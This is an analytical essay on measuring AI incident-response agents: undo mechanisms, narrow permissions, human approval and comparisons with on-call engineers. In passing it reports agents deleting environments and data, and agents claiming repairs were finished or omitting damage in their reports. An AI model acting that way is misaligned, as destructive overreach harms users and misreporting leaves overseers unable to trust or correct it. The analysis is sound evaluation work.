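A benchmark couldn't settle the matter either. If both agents had clean records over 270 runs, the bound for each would be 1 in 90, which corresponds to an expected loss of up to 112 minutes per incident. That uncertainty is ten times the 11 minutes that separate the agents on the other measures. (Averaging also understates the danger to a small company that might not survive losing its data.)

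### How Stratus undoes its mistakes

The main reply to this problem is that an agent doesn't have to be right every time if it can reverse its mistakes. Chen and colleagues designed Stratus around a rule they call *transactional no-regression*, which borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. For Stratus, each attempted fix is a transaction:

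1. The agent records the state of the system and its severity score.
2. It carries out its plan, which can contain at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. If the severity is higher or the system has crashed, a separate undo program reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

For example, moving programs off a faulty machine might raise the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. Installing a bad software image might raise the severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the old image and the severity returns to 15.

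The rule assumes that only one of Stratus's agents can change the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that every plan has a limited length. If these assumptions hold and the fault itself doesn't get worse in the meantime, the severity after each attempt can't be higher than it was when the incident began, because each attempt either doesn't raise it or is undone.

To make undo possible, Stratus rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones. When the agent tries to delete a file, for instance, Stratus moves the file to a backup volume instead. It also blocks the deletion of a namespace, which can hold a whole application, and any command that opens an interactive session. The agents that detect and diagnose failures have read-only access.

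Stratus solved nine of 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could undo its failed fixes, but only three when it couldn't. That is a large drop, though from a small sample. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem, Stratus solved two. Retrying therefore helps little unless the agent first undoes its failed fix, probably because each failed fix makes the system harder to repair.

Stratus averaged 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 seconds when it had only one attempt. AIOpsLab's own agent averaged 223 seconds and solved six problems. Of the four agents tested with GPT-4o, Stratus solved the most problems but would rank last by average time.

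The experiments measured success but didn't count how often each version left lasting damage. They show that undo helps an agent repair a system, but not how much harm it prevents. Chen and colleagues warn that without undo, side effects too subtle to set off an alert could build up even if the benchmark score stays the same, as it did on ITBench.

### What undo cannot restore

The guarantee covers the system before and after each attempt, but users are also affected during it. If the severity rises from 15 to 30 during an attempt, requests fail, and restoring the old settings doesn't recover them.

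Undo also doesn't help with damage that leaves the severity score unchanged, such as a deleted backup. Only blocking the command in advance protects against such damage, and Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

Restoring a Kubernetes system's settings is relatively easy, because Kubernetes keeps a description of the intended configuration and works to match it. Restoring an application's data is harder. If an agent puts back a database's old configuration, the rows that the database deleted in the meantime don't return. A rollback also can't recall an email or make leaked data secret again. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is still a practical challenge for data inside applications and for actions that affect anything outside the system.

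*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a broader approach for tasks that involve files, databases and web services at once. Every change would carry the identifier of the task that made it, so that software could find and reverse all of that task's changes. The software would restore an old version where the system keeps one, and otherwise take a compensating action, such as refunding a payment.

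Undoing an agent's changes is harder when others are changing the system at the same time, because the undo must not erase their work. Stratus avoids this problem among its own agents with a lock that lets only one of them write at a time. But during a real incident, engineers and automatic scaling programs also change the system, and the lock doesn't stop them. Rolling back to an earlier state could then remove an engineer's fix.

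The Replit case also suggests that an agent that causes a loss shouldn't decide whether to attempt a recovery, because Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

### Narrow permissions and human approval

Companies can also restrict the agent's permissions. By either account of the incident, there would have been no outage if Kiro's role hadn't allowed it to delete the environment. Narrow permissions work whether or not the agent recognizes the danger, and in UnderSpecBench, agents usually didn't.

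Restricting an agent's permissions makes some incidents impossible for it to fix. Suppose agent A can no longer change stored data, and its pass@1 falls from 0.80 to 0.70 because an engineer has to handle the incidents that need such changes. Its average time without service rises from 24.4 to 32.6 minutes. If the restriction removes the risk of data loss entirely, the company avoids 20.2 minutes of expected loss per incident in exchange for 8.2 more minutes without service, but the restricted agent would look worse on a benchmark.

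Permissions can't prevent every kind of damage. Rolling back a release or redirecting traffic is often the right repair, but an agent allowed to do either can do it to the wrong service. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that permission rules combined with purpose-built tools reduced boundary violations by coding agents by up to 52% without hurting their task performance. If severe damage also fell by 52%, which the study doesn't establish, a risk of 1 in 500 would become about 1 in 1,000.

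A company can require an engineer to approve actions that an agent sometimes needs to take but can't undo. The benefit depends on how carefully the engineer reviews them. If the engineer stops nine in ten of agent A's destructive commands, approval saves 18 minutes of expected loss per incident, so it is worthwhile if it delays the average repair by less than that. If the engineer stops only one in ten, it saves two minutes.

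People may approve commands carelessly. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may well have been harmless, but someone who has just approved twenty safe commands is likely to read the next one less closely.

Asking for approval less often would reduce both the delay and the attention required. If only irreversible commands need approval, and they come up in one incident in ten, a 15-minute wait adds an average of 1.5 minutes per incident. The system should decide when to ask based on the command, because agents in UnderSpecBench asked more questions when the target was unclear, but hardly any more when a mistake would have been harder to undo.

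## How agents compare with human responders

Whether an agent's delays and risks are acceptable depends on the alternative, which is usually an on-call engineer. Comparisons of an agent's repair time with a human team's MTTR, which vendors and researchers often make, are usually invalid because the two figures cover different parts of an incident and often come from different incidents.

### The same outage on two clocks

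A human team's MTTR normally includes the time needed to page responders, gather the right people, exchange messages between teams and get approval for risky changes. An agent in a benchmark skips nearly all of this. Fu and colleagues, for instance, start Incident-Arena's clock only after the system has passed its readiness checks, and the agent never has to wait for a teammate.

In Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, some customers waited 307 minutes for their service. The responsible team spent 25 of those minutes finding and stopping the faulty clean-up task. Suppose an agent had done that part in two minutes. Its vendor could truthfully report that investigation time fell by 92%. Someone who compared the agent's two minutes with the length of the whole outage would get 99%. But if the rest of the response took as long as before, customers would have waited 284 minutes, only 7% less.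 (The real gain might have been larger, because the task may still have been withdrawing address blocks while the team looked for it.)

*Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) compares the time its system and engineers take to find the cause of a problem in a mobile app. The system ranks the service calls most likely to be responsible. One analysis takes about two minutes, and the paper allows about ten minutes for repeated runs, compared with roughly three hours for engineers. The three hours include all of the engineers' work, but the ten minutes include only computing time, not the time needed to check the suggestions. The true cause was missing from the system's top five suggestions in 12% of cases.

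Agents and people also handle different incidents, since automation tends to take the easy ones and leave the rest to people. If a team has ten incidents a month, five taking 10 minutes each to repair and five taking 110, its MTTR is 60 minutes. Suppose an agent then takes over the five short ones and also needs 10 minutes for each. The agent's MTTR is 10 minutes and the engineers' is now 110. The agent looks eleven times as fast, although every repair takes as long as it did before.

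### People and agents on the same faults

Giving both sides the same faults avoids this problem. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems and human database administrators (DBAs) on 106 scenarios on live PostgreSQL databases. Before each run, the benchmark restores the database from a snapshot and checks that the scenario is in place. A run earns a "Safe Pass" if the responder breaks no safety constraint and either the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone.

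| Responder | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human DBAs | Safe Pass | 93.4% |
| Best automated system | Safe Pass | 17.9% |
| All eight automated systems | Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| All eight automated systems | Successful outcome | 19.6% |
| All eight automated systems | Safe Pass | 12.4% |

The humans succeeded in 99 of the 106 scenarios and the best system in 19, so the humans succeeded in at least 80 where that system failed. Luck can't explain a gap this large, even though each system had only one run per scenario. A few very hard scenarios can't explain it either, because the automated systems averaged only 19.6% on the easy ones. About 166 of their 848 runs succeeded and 105 earned a Safe Pass, so more than a third of the successes apparently broke a safety constraint.

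The significance of the 93.4% for a company depends on the conditions the human DBAs worked under. An expert with a whole day and colleagues to consult is much harder to beat than a tired engineer working alone at night. The abstract doesn't identify the DBAs or give their time limits, tools or repair times, so it supports a comparison of success but not of speed.

Speed could matter even with such a large gap. In the earlier example, a successful attempt by the agent took 10 minutes and a failed one wasted 30. With a success rate of 17.9%, trying the agent first would save time only if an engineer needed more than about two and a half hours per incident and failed attempts did no harm.

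The best system's score is also probably out of date. The benchmark appeared in July 2026, and its two specialized database agents ran on GPT-5.5. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 56.24 for an agent using the newer GPT-6 Astra on 454 other database problems. That score includes a language model's grade for the written diagnosis, so it isn't comparable with a Safe Pass rate. Zhao and colleagues also describe DBA-Bench as having 241 cases on two database systems, so an up-to-date comparison would also need new human results.

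DiagDBench would be a poor choice for comparing agents with human responders because its developers used a reference agent's performance to select challenging cases. Fu and colleagues similarly designed Incident-Arena's tasks around weaknesses in current models. People would have an advantage on problems chosen because agents struggle with them. A fair comparison requires faults selected without using either group's results.

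Other direct comparisons are hard to find. Wang, Lim and colleagues demonstrate a contest between a person and an automated tuner in *Automated Database Tuning vs. Human-Based Tuning in a Simulated Stressful Work Environment*. Tuning a database for speed is related to ending an outage, but it is a different task.

### What the deployment figures measure

Companies that sell agents report much better results. When AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available, it claimed that the agent cuts MTTR "from hours to minutes". Shan and Ratchford write in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* that Datadog's Bits AI SRE shortens time to resolution "by up to 95%". Research papers also report large reductions. *DBAgent*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, does so for a Huawei database agent, and *Diviner* (2026) does so for an agent that investigates failures in large-scale infrastructure.

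| Agent | Reduction | What someone timed | Baseline | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent, preview users | Up to 75% | MTTR, as customers and partners reported it | None given with the figure | The best reported result |
| AWS DevOps Agent, Western Governors University | 77% | Total resolution time (28 minutes) | An estimate of two hours | One |
| AWS DevOps Agent, another customer | 64% | MTTR (3.25 hours) | MTTR before adoption (9.07 hours) | Infrastructure incidents |
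| Bits AI SRE | Up to 95% | Time to resolution | None given | No selection rule given |
| DBAgent at a Chinese bank | 87% | Average handling time | The earlier average | Database diagnoses across more than 15 clusters |
| Diviner | 52% | Time from detection to mitigation | Incidents before expert-written workflows were available | Incidents with a recorded use of the agent |

Engineers stayed involved throughout, so these figures all compare engineers working with an agent to engineers working without one, rather than an agent alone to people.

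AWS attributes the 75% to preview customers and partners, but says "up to", so the typical customer may have gained much less. For the university, AWS compares a measured time with an estimate of how long the same incident would have taken otherwise, and nobody can check that estimate.

The 64% reduction, which AWS quotes from a customer, at least compares two measured averages. Davidovič calls this type of before-and-after comparison "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis", but a drop this large could be real. If the customer's incidents varied as much as those at Davidovič's Company B, about 80 incidents before and 80 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. With ten before and ten after, the drop would be only about one standard error. The customer also connected the agent to its logs, tickets and code, and some of the benefit may have come from having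 them in one place.

Bits AI SRE investigates incidents. If it shortens only the investigation, it can reach Datadog's figure of a 95% cut in total time only when the investigation took up at least 95% of that time. In Cloudflare's February outage, diagnosis took 25 minutes, or 8% of the total. A 95% reduction is possible when the cause is hard to find and the fix is quick, but it can't be typical of incidents with long recoveries.

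DBAgent also leaves repairs to people. When it ran at the bank from July to September 2025, it had read-only access, and administrators had to approve any risky change. The 87% is the reduction in the time taken to handle a case after DBAgent automated the diagnosis and drafted a solution. Four of DBAgent's developers also worked on DBA-Bench, in which the best automated system safely repaired 17.9% of the scenarios. The two results are compatible, because an agent that rarely completes a safe repair alone can still save an expert hours of reading metrics and query plans.

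*Diviner* provides the strongest evidence of the six. The time it measures includes investigation, coordination and mitigation, and the paper states that this is not the agent's running time. The 95% confidence interval for the 52% reduction is 45.7 to 57.9%, which rules out chance as the main explanation. It doesn't rule out selection, because teams may have used the agent mostly on incidents with good telemetry or on days with enough staff. The paper acknowledges such differences. It also reports a simpler comparison of all assisted and unassisted incidents, which gives a reduction of about two-thirds, so the estimate depends on the comparison group.

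### Trials of people working with AI

Assigning the agent at random would remove the selection problem, and researchers have done this in related work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They also spent 53% more of their time on malicious emails and didn't simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. That is encouraging for companies that rely on engineers to review an agent's proposals, though an email is easier to judge than a change to a live system.

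An earlier Microsoft experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found that an AI assistant saved administrators about 30% of their time and made them about 35% more accurate. Both studies come from Microsoft, which sells the product.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) is closer to incident response because it measured MTTR in live security work. Three months after organizations adopted Microsoft's assistant, their MTTR had fallen by 30% relative to a control group, but the differences in the first two months were not statistically significant. Repair times vary so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain even with a control group. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the third month from almost no reduction to about 51%.

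AI can also slow people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each programming task, and developers took about 20% longer when AI was allowed. Those tools are long out of date, but the study's design would suit incident response well. Because it randomizes tasks rather than people, each person works both with and without AI, so differences in skill matter much less.

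Studies of on-call engineers haven't yet met this standard. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed a team of eight engineers for eight weeks without an agent and then eight weeks with one. They rotated weekly, so each engineer would have covered one week in each phase. This balances skill across the phases, but one bad week could still change the result. *ARGUS* (2026) tested an agent on ten injected faults and interviewed six on-call engineers about its usefulness and its effect on their speed. Timing those engineers on the ten faults, with and without the agent, would have provided much better evidence.

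### Damage that engineers cause

Human responders need the same scrutiny as agents, because they also break things. Engineers' mistakes started Cloudflare's February outage and the IBM database incident behind ITBench. Both mistakes happened during maintenance, but engineers use many of the same commands in repairs, usually under more pressure. Even the DBAs in DBA-Bench missed a Safe Pass in 7 of the 106 scenarios.

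A fair comparison of the damage agents and people cause requires giving both the same permissions and backups, because these largely determine how much harm a mistake does. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) demonstrated this in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, using a script instead of an agent. They ran 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, on four database systems. The results would be the same if a person had typed the commands. With the minimum backups that the vendors recommend, the researchers recovered every protected row that these mistakes had destroyed.

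The researchers then ran small language models on nine database systems with default settings. The share of trials that permanently destroyed original data ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 11% on Valkey. Part of the difference came from how the researchers set up each system. Still, an engineer working on Cassandra could easily look more careful than an agent working on Valkey, even if both made the same mistakes.

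Incident-Arena could also provide a human baseline. Fu and colleagues found that 47% of the repairs that restored service failed the safety gate, but they tested only agents. If experienced engineers failed the gate almost as often under the same hidden rules, the rules would probably be too strict. If engineers rarely failed it, the 47% figure would be much stronger evidence against the agents.

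### Taking over from a failed agent

When an agent fails, an engineer has to finish the job, so the agent's own repair time is less important than the time the whole team needs. In the earlier example, an agent with a pass@1 of 0.6 reduced the average time without service from 60 minutes to 42. That assumed that a failed run doesn't make the engineer's work any harder. If each failed run adds *x* minutes because the engineer must first find and undo the agent's changes, the average becomes

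42 + 0.4 × *x*

and the benefit disappears once *x* reaches 45 minutes. A failed run can also help. If the agent's notes save the engineer 15 minutes, the average falls to 36.

The example also assumed that someone calls the engineer at the 30-minute limit. But in about five in six of the failed runs in Incident-Arena, the agent reported that it had finished the repair, so no timeout would have prompted that call. An alert might still prompt it, unless the service had recovered and the repair was going to fail later. If five in six of the example agent's failures went unnoticed for an extra hour, the average repair time would rise by 20 minutes to 62, slightly worse than with no agent.

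For the two GPT-6 models, between a quarter and a third of the failures were runs that never declared the repair complete, compared with less than a tenth for most other models. Pass@1 counts these the same as runs that wrongly declared the repair complete, but a run that times out is easier to hand over to a human responder because everyone knows the incident is still open.

The engineer also needs to know what the agent did. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable report of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports the agents did write missed or denied the change. The models were small and had only 15 turns, so stronger agents may do better. A company can avoid most of this problem by using separate software to record every command and give the list to the engineer.

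A team could also page an engineer as soon as it starts the agent. If the two don't interfere, the average in the example falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 minutes. However, an engineer then has to respond to every incident, including the 60% that the agent would have fixed alone. A comparison of agents and people should therefore count engineers' working time as well as users' waiting time.

### A trial that would settle the comparison

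A convincing trial would assign real incidents at random to one of three groups. Engineers would handle the first group without an agent. In the second, the agent would respond first and an engineer would take over if it failed. In the third, engineers would make every repair but could use the agent's diagnosis. The trial should assign whole outages rather than single alerts, because one outage can set off dozens of alerts, which could otherwise be split between groups.

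The trial should measure repair time the same way for all three groups, from when users are first affected until their service is restored. This includes the time spent on paging, approvals and any handover. If the incident returns within, say, a week, the trial should count it as unresolved. Where possible, the company should take the start and end times from telemetry, not from when a person or an agent declared the incident over.

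Engineers must be free to step in whenever an agent seems dangerous. An incident they take over should still count toward the group the company assigned it to. Otherwise the agent's hardest incidents would move into the human group, which would make the agent look better. *Diviner* could not avoid this kind of distortion, because it classified incidents by whether anyone had used the agent. If the company wants to keep its most critical systems out of the trial, it should exclude them before assigning any incidents, and the results would then apply only to the remaining systems.

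Comparing average repair times would take thousands of incidents, but comparing the share of incidents resolved within 30 minutes would take far fewer. If engineers alone resolve 60% in that time and the agent raises this to 80%, about 80 incidents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would need about 240 incidents, which a company with 100 incidents a year would take almost two and a half years to collect. The agent would be obsolete by then, so several companies would have to run the trial together.

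For each incident, the trial should also record who stepped in and why, how many minutes engineers worked, and what harm the response caused. Reviewers could compare the system before and after the repair to find lost data, widened permissions and disturbed services, without knowing who made the repair. They should apply the same rules to engineers and agents. A trial of this size could compare common side effects but not rare disasters.

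Staged faults could give results sooner and include some of those rare dangers. Suppose eight engineers each face the same 40 faults, with the agent's help on 20 chosen at random for each engineer. This would produce 320 runs, with about four assisted and four unassisted runs of each fault. The agent could then attempt each fault four times alone, because it can start each run with no memory of the last. Engineers can't repeat a fault because they would remember the answer. Staged faults leave out the wait for someone to answer a page at night, so they can compare skill and safety, but measuring how much sooner users get their service back would require the live trial.
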